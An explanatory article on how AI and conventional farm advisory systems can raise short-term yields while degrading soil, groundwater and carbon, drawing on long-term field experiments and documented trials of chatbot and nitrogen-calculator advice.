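# AI farm advice, short-term yield and long-term soil health: how to set up and judge an advisory system

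## How farm advice can raise yields while the soil declines

Farm advisory software recommends what to plant, how much fertiliser and water to apply, and when to spray. Governments, fertiliser and seed companies, and start-ups supply it, and farmers receive the advice in a printed table, a phone app or a chat window. Most of these systems are designed to increase yield or profit in the coming season. Soil health, meaning the soil's continuing capacity to grow crops, hold water, cycle nutrients and support living things, changes over years and decades. A recommendation can therefore improve this year's harvest while damaging the soil in the long term.

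There is little direct evidence that AI advice has damaged soil over many years. But there is long-standing and fairly good evidence that ordinary farm practice can damage soil, often while yields rise, and software mostly recommends ordinary farm practice.

### Four kinds of advisory system

The oldest kind of advisory system is the rule table, which turns a few facts about a field into an action. A typical American rule for maize recommends about 21 kg of nitrogen per tonne of expected grain, minus a credit if soybeans grew there last year. For a farmer who expects 10 tonnes per hectare after soybeans, the recommendation is 210 kg minus a credit of 45, or 165 kg per hectare. Such rules have a poor record. *The Myth of Nitrogen Fertilization for Soil Carbon Sequestration*, by Khan, Mulvaney and colleagues, cites the group's earlier work on 102 trials on Illinois farms. The yield-based recommendation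 in those trials averaged 154 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while the most profitable rate averaged 90. Expected yield, the main input to the rule, had almost no correlation with the nitrogen a field needed.

A second kind of system combines a crop simulator with an optimiser. The simulator calculates crop growth and soil processes, usually day by day, from weather, soil and management. The optimiser runs it on thousands of candidate plans and picks the one with the highest objective, the number it is set to maximise. The output might be "60 kg of nitrogen at sowing, 80 kg in late spring, no third irrigation". If the objective is this season's profit, the condition of the soil after harvest doesn't affect which plan is picked, even if the simulator has calculated it.

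A trained policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly tries actions, usually in a simulator, and keeps whatever collects the most reward. The policy is a decision rule that maps today's conditions to today's action. For example, if the crop is flowering, the topsoil is dry and no rain is forecast, the rule might be to irrigate 25 mm. Nobody writes the rule by hand, and it can be hard to extract from the neural network.

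The last kind is the chatbot, a language model that answers questions in ordinary language. A farmer sends a photograph of yellowing leaves and receives the reply "this looks like nitrogen deficiency, apply 50 kg of urea per hectare". There may be no yield target anywhere in the software. The tilt towards the present season comes from the question, and from whatever advice the model learned from. (The three recommendations in quotation marks are illustrative.)

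### Why the damage comes late

*Agricultural practices can threaten soil resilience through changing feedback loops* (Carswell, Willcock and colleagues, 2025) reviews common farm practices, including tillage, nitrogen fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and grazing. It includes two cause-and-effect diagrams for each practice, one for the short term and one for repeated use over many years. Nearly every practice raises yield in the short-term diagrams, but many of the harmful effects appear only in the long-term ones.

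Tillage, for example, speeds up the breakdown of organic matter, which releases nutrients and helps the crop grow. After years of tillage, there is less organic matter left to break down, so the soil supplies fewer nutrients and its crumbs fall apart more easily. When yield starts to fall, the farmer adds fertiliser or ploughs deeper, and yield recovers. Yield is therefore an unreliable warning of soil decline, because these measures repeatedly hide the damage.

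The diagrams synthesize published work. They show the direction of each effect but not its size, so they cannot show how quickly problems would develop on a particular farm. The team ranked the threats mainly by how hard each is to undo, which is a sensible order for considering them.

**Erosion and compaction.** Erosion comes first because soil forms slowly, at about 25 mm in 1,000 years by the figure Carswell and colleagues use. Ploughing, overgrazing and clearing leave the ground bare, and wind and run-off carry the soil away. At that rate, a storm that strips one millimetre removes forty years of soil. This is roughly 13 tonnes per hectare, but a person in the field would probably not notice the loss. Heavy machines or animals compact wet ground by squeezing its pores shut, and ploughing to the same depth every year can form a hard layer that roots and rain struggle to get through. A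 single bad pass can compact the soil, and the effect can last for years.

**Salinisation and falling groundwater.** Irrigation water contains dissolved salt, which stays in the soil when crops take up the water or it evaporates. A field that gets 500 mm of irrigation a year, with one gram of salt per litre, receives five tonnes of salt per hectare every year. The salt accumulates unless rain or extra water flushes it below the roots. Salinisation affects about 20% of the world's irrigated land, according to Carswell and colleagues. Groundwater falls when farmers pump it faster than rain refills it, so they have to pump from deeper each season. The area equipped for irrigation grew by 11% between 2000 and 2015, much of it in places where water use already exceeded supply. Falling groundwater can also worsen salinisation, because farmers who run short of fresh water may turn to brackish water.

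**Pesticide resistance and loss of biodiversity**
A spray kills the susceptible weeds or insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Yield rises this season, but resistance builds over several seasons, often across a whole district, so one farm's records will not show who caused it. Some pesticides and their breakdown products also accumulate in the soil and harm non-target species. As many as 59% of the Earth's species live in soil, though that figure does not measure how fast they are being lost. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated that over 75% of crop genetic diversity was lost as farmers moved to a small number of varieties.

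**Acidification.** When soil microbes convert ammonium fertiliser to nitrate, each ammonium ion releases two hydrogen ions, which make the soil more acidic. Roots offset part of this acidity when they take up the nitrate. If the nitrate washes away instead, the acidity remains, and the nitrate carries off calcium and magnesium that would have buffered it. The best-known measurements come from *Significant acidification in major Chinese croplands* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2010), which combined two national soil surveys with paired sites and long-term monitoring fields and found a significant fall in pH between the 1980s and the 2000s. In four widespread cropping systems, nitrogen cycling released 20 to 221 kilomoles of hydrogen ions per hectare per year, compared with 0.4 to 2.0 from acid rain.

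Average soil pH fell by 0.13 to 0.80 units, with larger falls in vegetable soils than in cereal soils, as Down To Earth's *Fertilizers acidify soils* reported. The pH scale is logarithmic, so a drop of 0.80 means about six times the concentration of hydrogen ions. Meanwhile, grain output rose 54% between 1981 and 2007, and nitrogen use rose 191%. The farm advice of those years would have scored well if judged on harvests. Much of the fertiliser was also unnecessary. Peter Vitousek, one of Guo's co-authors, said in The Ecologist's *China using 'mind blowing' amount of fertiliser* that farmers could use almost half as much nitrogen without losing yield.

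Soils acidify at very different rates. In Chinese experiments that ran from 1990 to 2005, Meng, Xu and colleagues found that nitrogen fertiliser lowered soil pH by 0.29 units at one site and 0.89 at another (*Soil pH dynamics and nitrogen transformations under long-term chemical fertilization*). The rate depends on how much acid the farming produces and how much the soil can buffer, according to the review *Mitigation strategies for soil acidification based on optimal nitrogen management* (2024).

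The decline has since stopped. Researchers at the Institute of Soil Science used 7,024 regional surveys and a machine-learning model to trace the pH of China's topsoil from 1985 onwards (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *China's Cropland Acidification Has Ceased*, 2025). They estimate that it fell by about 0.25 pH units in total and reached a turning point around 2013, after policy reforms changed how farmers applied nitrogen. Other estimates of the average national fall, over somewhat different periods, range from about 0.1 to 0.4. Paddy soils have begun to recover, but dryland soils mostly have not, and the model projects that a full return to 1980s levels is unlikely by 2040. Carswell and colleagues rank acidification low among the threats because lime reverses it, which is fair where farmers can get lime, but many cannot.

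**Nitrate leaching.** Nitrate is negatively charged and clay particles carry mostly negative charge, so the soil holds nitrate weakly and heavy rain washes it below the roots. The farmer loses the nitrogen within weeks, but it may take years to show up in wells or rivers downstream. The nitrogen available to leach is the surplus, the amount applied beyond what the grain removes. Khan and colleagues estimated this surplus for American maize from 1994 to 2001. Illinois farmers applied about 769,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year and removed 569,000 in grain, leaving a surplus of 200,000 tonnes. Part of such a surplus escapes as gas or stays in the soil, so the figure estimates how much nitrogen could leach rather than how much did.

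Neighbouring Iowa grew more maize with a surplus of only 30,000 tonnes. Khan and colleagues attributed the difference to education programmes in the 1990s, which urged farmers to test the soil for nitrate in spring and apply less. The gap is large and suggests that advice can also reduce the surplus, although comparing two states is not a controlled experiment.

**Loss of organic carbon.** Soil organic carbon makes up about half of the soil's organic matter, which is the remains of plants and soil organisms. It is a common but incomplete measure of soil health. Microbes eat the organic matter and breathe out its carbon as carbon dioxide, and ploughing speeds this up. In an Illinois trial of maize and soybeans from 1989 to 2000, one of many that Khan and colleagues tabulated, carbon in the top 75 cm of soil fell from 51.4 to 37.7 tonnes per hectare under the mouldboard plough and from 52.1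 to 47.0 without ploughing. Most soils lose carbon more slowly than this.

### The carbon balance

Let C be the stock of organic carbon in tonnes per hectare. Each year the crop and any manure add an amount I that survives the first rapid decay, and microbes break down a fixed fraction k of what is there:

dC/dt = I − kC

The stock stops changing when additions equal losses, which happens at C = I/k. If it starts from some other value C₀, it approaches that steady state along an exponential curve:

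C(t) = I/k + (C₀ − I/k)e^(−kt)

Suppose k is 0.02 per year and a field receives 1.2 tonnes of lasting carbon per hectare per year. Its steady state is 1.2/0.02 = 60 tonnes. Now the farmer takes advice to sell the straw, and the yearly input drops to 0.9 tonnes. The new steady state is 45, so the decision will eventually cost 15 tonnes, a quarter of the stock. It does so at this pace:

| Years after the change | Carbon left (t/ha) | Share of the eventual loss |
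|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7 | 2% |
| 10 | 57.3 | 18% |
| 20 | 55.1 | 33% |
| 35 | 52.4 | 50% |
| 50 | 50.5 | 63% |
| 100 | 47.0 | 86% |

The first year's loss is half a percent of the stock. Repeat soil samples from a single plot can easily differ by 5%, so for roughly a decade nobody could tell this field from one where nothing had changed. The income from the straw, however, comes in the first year. Half of the eventual loss takes ln 2/k years, here about 35, whatever the size of the change in management.

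Some carbon in real soils turns over in months and some lasts for centuries, so using a single k is a simplification. But the shape of the curve does occur in practice. In the 1970s, Rothamsted scientists fitted an exponential of this kind to the build-up of soil nitrogen on a plot that had received farmyard manure every year for decades.

Yield and soil can also improve together under this equation. A bigger crop leaves more roots and stubble, which raises I and therefore the steady state. Whether this happens in a given field depends on how much of the extra growth stays there and whether the practice that produced it also raised k.

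### Two very long experiments

Broadbalk, a field at Rothamsted in England, has grown winter wheat every year since autumn 1843. John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert started the experiment to find out how long the land could keep yielding and what it would run out of first. They gave long strips of the field different fertilisers, farmyard manure, or nothing, and their successors have continued the experiment. Poulton, Johnston and colleagues report in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK* that since 1968 grain yields have doubled with the move to short-strawed varieties, and the best now exceed 12 tonnes per hectare in some years.

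A field can grow wheat for 180 years, much of it on synthetic fertiliser, and still give excellent crops, but this one has had a lot of upkeep. The scientists lime the soil regularly to hold its pH. They have also controlled weeds, first by fallowing parts of the field and later by spraying it. By the 1920s, weeds had become so bad that yields fell on every treatment. An advisory system scored on one season's profit might advise skipping the lime, because lime costs money this year and the acid it neutralises mostly hasn't hurt the crop yet.

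Broadbalk also has a case where yield and soil condition clearly move together. The first wheat after a two-year break with other crops out-yields continuous wheat by more than 3 tonnes per hectare, mainly because the break starves out soil-borne pests and diseases. This wheat often needs less nitrogen to reach its best yield. The benefit comes in a later season than the decision to grow the break crops, so software that optimises each season separately would not account for it.

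The Morrow Plots at the University of Illinois in Urbana date from 1876, and some have grown maize continuously ever since. Synthetic fertiliser was introduced in 1955 and raised yields by up to 140% on one previously unfertilised plot. From then on, managers also left the stalks and leaves on most of the fertilised plots instead of removing them. This makes the plots a nearly ideal test of whether bigger crops increase soil carbon, and the result is discouraging. Khan and colleagues estimate that over 51 seasons of continuous maize, crop residues returned 276 tonnes of carbon per hectare to the fertilised plot and 81 to the unfertilised one. Yet soil carbon in the top 46 cm went from 94.3 to 94.0 tonnes per hectare on the fertilised plot, while it rose from 94.3 to 98.0 on the unfertilised one.

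That comparison is uncertain because each treatment is a single plot and neither change is statistically significant. Khan and colleagues also had to estimate the soil's density in 1955, which nobody had measured, to convert concentrations into tonnes. In the top 15 cm alone, the fertilised plot did slightly better.

Rotating crops did more for soil carbon than adding fertiliser. In 2005 the fertilised plot that rotated maize, oats and alfalfa hay held 44.9 tonnes of carbon in its top layer, compared with 36.9 tonnes in the one under continuous maize, though it had received less than half as much nitrogen. Maize in the rotation also yielded about a third more between 1982 and 2002. On these plots rotation benefited both the soil and the maize, but it meant growing less profitable crops in two of every three years.

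### Does nitrogen fertiliser burn up soil carbon?

In 2007, Khan and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that nitrogen fertiliser itself depletes soil carbon by feeding the microbes that decompose it. In the equation's terms, fertiliser raises k by more than it raises I. Mulvaney, Khan and Ellsworth (2009), in *Synthetic Nitrogen Fertilizers Deplete Soil Nitrogen*, extended the claim to the soil's nitrogen reserves. If they are right, almost every system that recommends fertiliser is giving advice that contributes to soil decline.

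The largest carbon losses on the Morrow Plots, between 10.7 and 23.2 tonnes per hectare, occurred under the heaviest fertilisation, 336 kg of nitrogen per hectare whenever maize was grown. Those plots had also received manure from 1904 to 1966, and the manure stopped when the heavy fertiliser began. *Nitrogen Fertilizer and Soil Organic Matter*, by Wade and McGuire, recounts that the published responses pointed to this change, arguing that sixty years of manure had raised the carbon stock and that it fell back once the manure stopped. Khan's figures also show that the fertilised plots with no history of manure had no significant change in their total stock, while the plot under maize, oats and hay that never received any fertiliser lost 11.4 tonnes.

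Khan and colleagues had also listed dozens of experiments elsewhere in which soil carbon fell under nitrogen fertiliser. McGuire checked nineteen of them and found that in sixteen, the unfertilised plots had lost more carbon. In *Comments on 'Synthetic nitrogen fertilizers deplete soil nitrogen'*, Powlson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2010) based their argument on Rothamsted's experiments, comparing fertilised soil with unfertilised soil beside it. The trade magazine Better Farming, in *Jumping to conclusions about soil carbon*, had already complained about the paper's title and its "whiff of sensation and controversy".

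The two sides were largely using different baselines. The field in the table starts with 60 tonnes of carbon. Its input is 0.9 tonnes a year with fertiliser and 0.6 without, because the unfertilised crop is smaller. After fifty years the fertilised half holds 50.5 tonnes and the unfertilised half 41.0. The fertilised soil has lost 9.5 tonnes since the start, but it holds 9.5 tonnes more than the unfertilised soil. Only the second comparison shows the effect of fertiliser. Many American fields were still losing the carbon that had built up under prairie before they were ploughed. Broadbalk was not, because people were already cropping it by 1623 and perhaps in Roman times.

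The Illinois group stood by its position, replying that doing better than a plot starved of nutrients for a century proves little and that a farmer needs to know whether the soil is gaining or losing carbon. Its best argument is that the soil's carbon stock fell even though carbon inputs rose, from only about 2 tonnes per hectare a year under the old manure to 4.3 to 5.3 tonnes from the residues that followed. A likely reply is that more of the carbon in manure lasts because a cow has already digested it.

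Later evidence has mostly contradicted them. Wade and McGuire cite two large meta-analyses which found that added nitrogen increases soil carbon, both short-lived and persistent. Rocci and colleagues (2021) used 428 observations from 52 studies, and Tang and colleagues (2023) used 803 comparisons from 98 studies. Wade works for Syngenta, a company that sells farm chemicals and seed, though other researchers carried out the meta-analyses. Both meta-analyses pool forests and grassland with cropland, and they too compare treated plots with untreated ones.

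On balance, nitrogen fertiliser at sensible rates probably does not cause soil carbon loss, and usually slows it. Fertilised soil can still lose carbon, however, and the Morrow Plots results support Khan on that narrower point. Anyone judging an advisory system therefore needs to compare a field with its own past to see whether the soil is declining, and with a similar field farmed without the advice to see whether the advice is the cause. They also need to measure more than carbon. Khan and colleagues note that nitrogen can raise soil carbon when nobody corrects the acidity it causes, because organic matter decomposes more slowly in acid soil. A dashboard that showed only carbon could therefore make acidifying soil look as if it were improving.

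### The warning about AI

All of this happened without AI. In 2022, Asaf Tzachor and colleagues from the University of Cambridge, Reichman University in Israel and the agricultural research network CGIAR argued that machine learning could repeat the pattern. Earlier farm technologies, they wrote, raised yields but also brought pollution, new pests and loss of biodiversity, and machine learning that puts yield first could do the same. They listed soil degradation caused by a decision-support system optimised for crop yield among the long-term risks that developers should try to foresee.

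They also described how software might do more harm than a bad habit on one farm. If the same few algorithms fertilise and irrigate the same crop over a very large area, one model error or badly calibrated sensor could over-fertilise all of it at once, damaging the soil's microbes and possibly causing large-scale crop failure. Their proposals included foresight exercises before release, ecologists on the design team, and trials in closely supervised "digital sandboxes" before wide use.

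Tzachor and colleagues offered this as a warning. They measured no soil and reported no field that an AI system had degraded. The warning is based on the record of older practices and on the fact that a program built to maximise this year's yield leaves out long-term soil health, just as a farmer or a fertiliser table with that aim does.

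## Learn from documented cases of farm advice

Tzachor and colleagues published their warning in 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Since then, researchers have let a chatbot manage real maize plots, and Indian state governments have put farm assistants on millions of phones. Most of these cases lasted one season or less, and nobody tracked the soil. Efficient irrigation and nitrogen calculators have been in use longer, and their results show what a short trial can miss. The useful facts about each case are what the advice was, what people measured and for how long, and what they didn't measure.

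### ChatGPT in a Nebraska maize contest

Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS) is a yearly contest in which University of Nebraska–Lincoln staff farm small plots according to competing teams' instructions. In 2024, Nipuna Chamara and colleagues at the university entered OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o in the irrigated maize contest at North Platte. They gave it records of past contests, soil laboratory reports, readings from weather and soil-moisture sensors, and the organisers' emails requesting each decision. The model chose the seed, the date for killing the cover crop, and the amounts of nitrogen and water, and it also advised on insecticide.

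The AI's plots ranked 8th in yield and 13th in agronomic efficiency out of 31. Agronomic efficiency is the extra grain over an unfertilised plot, divided by the nitrogen applied. Walters (2026), one of the researchers, adds in *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* that the AI's yield was significantly above the farmers' average, but that its plots produced less grain than average per unit of irrigation water.

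The researchers occasionally adjusted the model's recommendations when they had information that it didn't have, and they made the decisions about selling the grain themselves. University staff chose the tillage and herbicides for every team. The model also lacked some important inputs, including live weather forecasts and the cost of irrigation. Without a cost for water, none of its inputs favoured using less, which may explain the heavy irrigation.

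The trial was also very small. Each team had three randomised plots covering less than 0.2 hectares in total, according to TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report*. Randomising the plots made it less likely that a team would do well because of better ground, but the trial still covered only one field in one year. The yields of the teams in 8th and 15th place differed by only 3%. Much stronger models have since replaced ChatGPT-4o, so the ranking is a poor guide to how well AI would do today.

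TAPS does not say which entry was the AI's, but it was probably Farm 20, which matches both of the AI's published ranks. Farm 20 applied 235 kg of nitrogen per hectare, about 10% more than average, and 284 mm of water, about 40% more. It made a profit of about $25 per hectare, while the winner made $440. Farm 20 and nine other teams also sprayed insecticide, but entomologists who inspected the plots afterwards found no economic benefit from spraying that year. Extra water and an unnecessary spray cost the farmer little in one season, but farms across a district that did the same every year could draw down an aquifer and breed resistant insects.

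The contest's efficiency scores also leave out the nitrogen that the crop takes from the soil. The winner of the efficiency prize applied 123 kg of nitrogen per hectare and harvested 17.9 tonnes of maize. A tonne of maize grain contains roughly 12 kg of nitrogen, so the harvest removed about 215 kg, 92 kg more than the team applied. The difference came mostly from the soil, including any nitrogen left by the previous year's soybeans. This may be good farming for one year, because the leftover nitrate might otherwise have leached. If the farmer did it every year without soybeans or manure to replace the nitrogen, the soil's reserves would shrink while the efficiency score stayed high. Staff took soil samples in March, before planting, and pooled them across whole blocks of plots, so the samples cannot show how any team's decisions affected its soil.

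Chamara competed again in 2025, with AI that could look up weather and market prices itself. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026), an article on the trade site Farms.com, reports that the AI advised selling maize early because of new tariffs, and that his team took first place for yield in the irrigated maize contest at Mead, another university site. But Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026) names a different winner. Both could be right if the AI's plots had the highest yield but were not eligible for the prize. Something similar happened at North Platte in 2024, when a university comparison plot slightly out-yielded the prize winner. Leaving that plot out of the ranking would explain why Farms.com puts the AI 7th in 2024 rather than 8th.

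The 2025 contest was on different land, so no plot has had two years of the AI's advice. The two seasons therefore provide no evidence of how its effects build up.

### Advice on paper and advice on phones

In 2023, Tzachor and another group of colleagues tested ChatGPT's advice for cassava growers in Nigeria. Koo, Devare and King, in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, call ChatGPT's answers about weed control "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful". Some were too generic and did not say, for example, which practice suited which stage of growth. Others recommended materials that a small farmer might not be able to afford.

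The group judged only the text. Nobody grew cassava with the advice, so the test did not follow the soil over time or measure yield, weeds or herbicide residues. The model is also long out of date. The complaint about cost is still useful because the person who asked may be unable to follow even a correct answer.

In a similar comparison by the Borlaug Institute for South Asia (BISA), Durgude's *Can AI Teach Farmers?* checked crop calendars from the chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Julious against standard agronomic practice. Some recommended too much nitrogen and too little phosphorus and potassium. They also often failed to split the fertiliser into smaller doses. Splitting matters for both the crop and the environment, because one large early dose leaves more nitrate in the soil for rain to wash away.

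The scoring deserves some caution. Durgude names DeepSeek as closest to the standard sowing date of 30 March, but DeepSeek suggested 15 March and Gemini was closer with 1 April. More importantly, standard practice received a perfect 10 in every category because it was the benchmark, so the scores measure agreement with current advice. In a district where the standard nitrogen rate is too high, a chatbot would lose marks for recommending a better one. The comparison was also done on paper, without growing a crop or measuring soil.

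Services that farmers use have mostly reported how many people they reach. FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, answers questions by text, voice and video in Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Grounding AI in practice* (Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju) reports that FarmerChat engaged over 165,000 farmers and answered over 200 million queries between April 2024 and March 2025. That would be about 1,200 queries per farmer, or more than three a day, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

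India's public assistants are larger. MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot in the state of Maharashtra, answers questions about pests, prices and weather, and gives the source of each answer. Farmers and frontline staff downloaded it more than 3 million times within a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Kerala's platform, KATHIR, holds data on more than 3 million farmers, and a new assistant there will advise on irrigation, fertiliser and pests. The World Bank, which supports both, quotes farmers who like getting an immediate answer in their own language. That is a benefit, especially where one extension officer may serve 5,000 farmers. But downloads and testimonials don't show whether farmers changed their fertiliser rate, or what happened to the soil if they did.

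One small trial looked at what farmers decided. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot that combines live readings from field sensors with a language model and sends advice over WhatsApp. At each of two sites, the researchers observed farmers for 15 days, gave them a dashboard for the next 15, and then replaced it with the chatbot for another 15. Farmers had largely stopped using the dashboard by its second week, but they used the chatbot nearly every day. They also acted on its advice by postponing irrigation and correcting acidity.

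Correcting acidity helps protect soil over the long term, so this result is hopeful. But the chatbot always came last, when the farmers had already had a month to get used to the project and the crop was at a later stage. Two weeks is also far too short to find out whether the correction worked or whether farmers would keep it up.

Gakhar, Koo and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 190 sources relevant to rice farming in India for *Bridging agronomic science and context specific farm-level advisory through generative AI*. They concluded that one of the most serious gaps is between what the technology can do and proof that it benefits farmers. They also cite estimates that groundwater under the rice and wheat fields of the Indo-Gangetic Plains is falling by about a metre a year. Irrigation advice there could visibly help or harm wells within a few years, so its effect on them should be measured.

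### Finding the right nitrogen rate

Nitrogen calculators have had far more testing than chatbots, and the results are not encouraging. In 2020, Curtis Ransom and colleagues published a comparison of 31 recommendation tools for maize at 49 sites in eight Midwestern states, over three seasons. At each site they grew maize at several nitrogen rates, worked out after harvest which rate would have been most profitable, and compared each tool's recommendation with that rate. Only ten tools gave recommendations that correlated with the most profitable rate, and those explained at most a fifth of its variation.

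The same problem occurs with English wheat. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six commercial fields between 2010 and 2012. The national nutrient guide, RB209, recommended between 190 and 210 kg of nitrogen per hectare for all of them, but the most profitable rates ranged from 10 to 322 kg.

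Surprisingly, nearly all of the American tools earned about as much money as the best rate would have. The reason is the shape of the yield curve. Wang and colleagues describe the response of wheat to nitrogen with the equation

Y(N) = a·r^N + b(1 − r^N) + cN

where Y is the yield in tonnes per hectare and N is the nitrogen applied in kilograms. The yield with no nitrogen is a, while b and c set the height and slope of the curve where it levels off. They fix r at 0.9945, so each extra kilogram adds a little less grain than the one before. As an illustration, take a = 5, b = 11 and c = −0.005, and suppose that a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain:

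| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Yield minus fertiliser cost (t/ha of grain) |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | 7.78 | 6.94 |
| 217 (most profitable) | 8.10 | 7.02 |
| 267 | 8.29 | 6.95 |

Missing the best rate by 50 kg in either direction costs the farmer about 1% of the net return. But the highest rate in that range leaves roughly 90 kg more surplus nitrogen than the lowest, even after allowing for the nitrogen in the extra grain. A tool's effect on profit is therefore very little help in predicting its effect on water. In Ransom's comparison, the tools that set nitrogen by expected yield had the highest environmental costs but similar returns to the other tools.

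Wang and colleagues then tested AI advice in the field over three seasons, the longest published field test of such advice found so far. A machine-learning model predicted each field's yield curve and recommended the most profitable total dose for the season. In the third season, a language model could also rearrange the doses when growers reported a problem such as waterlogged ground. It could lower the season's total dose but not raise it, and an agronomist reviewed every change.

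In the first season, 2023–24, an early version of the model recommended 212 kg of nitrogen where standard practice was 180 kg. The extra nitrogen produced no extra grain at any of the three sites, and at one of them yield was significantly lower for reasons the researchers could not identify. Over the next two seasons, the later version used 21% less nitrogen than standard practice on average, with no significant loss of yield in any of the seven comparisons.

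The largest saving was at a commercial site in 2024–25, where the AI recommended 197 kg of nitrogen per hectare and the farm company's experts applied 320 kg. The AI plots yielded 7.16 tonnes per hectare and the others 7.52, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if it was real, the 123 kg of nitrogen saved would have been worth more than the lost grain at every price the researchers considered. The environmental benefit can be roughly estimated from the surplus, which is the nitrogen applied but not removed in the grain. Assuming ordinary grain moisture and 1 kg of nitrogen in about 5.7 kg of wheat protein, the grain's protein content implies a surplus of about 50 kg per hectare under the AI's advice and 150 kg under standard practice.

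A system built to maximise one season's profit cut the leachable surplus by about two-thirds, because the farm's usual rate was far above the point where extra nitrogen stopped paying for itself. Where farmers use too little fertiliser, a system with the same objective would recommend more. In the first season, this system recommended more even where it didn't help.

Grain protein fell under the cheaper advice at all five sites that season, significantly at four of them. This matters because wheat for bread normally needs 13% protein to sell at the higher price. In 2025–26 the adjusted advice held back a dose for late in the season, and protein was not significantly different from standard practice at either of the two sites. However, the nitrogen saving was also smaller that season, so the late dose may not fully explain the better result.

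The researchers ran trials for three seasons but used different fields each year, so they did not follow the same soil for three years. They measured nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, at three sites in one season and found no significant difference. They did not measure nitrate leaching or changes in soil carbon or pH.

The model was trained on 53 seasons of data from Broadbalk, but it treats each harvest as a separate case. Its inputs are the weather, soil type, variety, previous crop and section of the field. None of these shows whether the soil has lost carbon or become more acidic since the last harvest, so the model cannot account for either change.

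Better nitrogen advice has worked on a large scale in China. In 2018, Zhenling Cui and colleagues reported on a programme that ran from 2005 to 2015 and reached about 20.9 million smallholders. Researchers ran field trials across the country and used decision-support software to turn the results into local recommendations for maize, rice and wheat. More than a thousand researchers then worked with extension agents and fertiliser dealers to persuade farmers to adopt the recommendations. Average yields rose by about 11%, while nitrogen use fell by 15 to 18%.

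This programme is the best counter-example to the idea that higher yields must harm the soil. The farmers started with wasteful nitrogen rates, so they could improve both at once. The programme also reported lower nitrogen losses, but it estimated these rather than measuring them in each field, and its headline results do not include soil carbon or pH. China's topsoil stopped acidifying around 2013, which fits with lower nitrogen use, although national policy was also changing then.

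*Improving the sustainability of the wheat supply chain through multi-stakeholder engagement* describes a group of Chinese wheat farmers who took part in research and training. They applied 258 kg of chemical fertiliser per hectare, while typical farmers applied 304 kg. About half of them harvested 9 tonnes per hectare, compared with the typical 7.5. Farmers who join such a scheme may already have been better farmers, so training probably does not explain the whole difference. Persuading other farmers is hard. *Smallholder farmers can achieve more sustainable wheat production* reports that fewer than 40% of smallholders adopt improved practices. An app can deliver a recommendation for almost nothing, but the Chinese programme also paid for the local trials behind the recommendation and for people to explain it.

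### Efficient irrigation in Kansas

Heavy pumping for irrigation has been lowering the High Plains Aquifer under western Kansas for decades. From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, public programmes paid up to 75% of the cost of more efficient irrigation equipment. Most of the money went on dropped nozzles, which hang just above the crop so that less water evaporates or blows away. The equipment worked, and officials expected farmers to pump less.

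Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014) found in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?* that converting to efficient irrigation technology increased groundwater extraction on average, partly because farmers changed what they grew. Lin Lawell explained in an earlier article, *Paradox on the plains* (Lin, 2013), that many farmers used the water they saved to irrigate poorer soils or to grow more valuable crops that need more water, such as maize and alfalfa.

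An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the old nozzles deliver 80% of the pumped water to the crop and the new ones deliver 95%. A crop that needs 320 mm of irrigation used to require 400 mm of pumping and now requires 337 mm. If the farmer keeps growing it, the aquifer drains more slowly. But each millimetre that reaches the crop is now cheaper, so a crop that needs 450 mm may become worth growing. That crop takes 474 mm of pumping, which drains the aquifer faster than before the new nozzles were installed. Economists call this the rebound effect, and William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865.

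A one-season trial of the nozzles on a single field would have shown less waste and a healthy crop. It would have missed the harm, which came from what farmers planted afterwards and how much land they irrigated. The research detected the problem because it measured pumping over years and across a region. It was not designed to measure how the extra irrigation affected the soil, such as whether salt built up in the newly watered fields.

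Software that tells farmers when to irrigate has the same economic effect as a better nozzle. Tri-State Livestock News' *Where artificial intelligence meets water stewardship in agriculture* (2026) reports gains of 10 to 37% from technology-assisted irrigation of soybeans in Nebraska, with similar yields. The Kansas result is a good reason to doubt that such gains will benefit the aquifer on their own. They are more likely to do so in parts of Nebraska, because local authorities there limit how much farmers may pump over several years.

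Kansas has since tried limits too. In 2012 it approved a plan for one area of Sheridan County that allowed farmers 55 inches of water over five years, or about 280 mm a year, roughly 20% less than they had used before. AgManager.info, a farm economics site at Kansas State University, reports that groundwater use there has fallen by 34%, and concludes that improving efficiency by itself "does not work". The fall contrasts sharply with the result of the subsidy programme, although weather and crop prices also affect pumping, so the limit may not account for all of it.

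### Wrong advice and advice with a later cost

No published study appears to have measured the soil of the same fields for several years while farmers followed AI advice. The records that do exist look like this:

| Case | Advice | Measured | Duration | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska contest | Seed, nitrogen, water, sprays | Yield, profit, input efficiency | One season per site | Soil after harvest |
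| Nigerian cassava | Weed control | Experts' opinion of the text | No field trial | Crop, cost, soil |
| BISA comparison | Crop calendars, fertiliser | Agreement with standard practice | No field trial | Crop, leaching, soil |
| India's public assistants | General farm questions | Mostly reach and testimonials | Months | Effects on fields |
| English wheat | Nitrogen rate and timing | Yield, protein, some nitrous oxide | Three seasons, different fields | Leaching, carbon, pH |
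| US nitrogen tools | Nitrogen rate | Distance from the best rate | Three seasons | Change in the soil |
| Kansas irrigation | Efficient nozzles | Groundwater pumping | Several years | Condition of the soil |
| Chinese programme | Local crop management | Yield, nitrogen use, estimated losses | Ten years | Carbon and pH |

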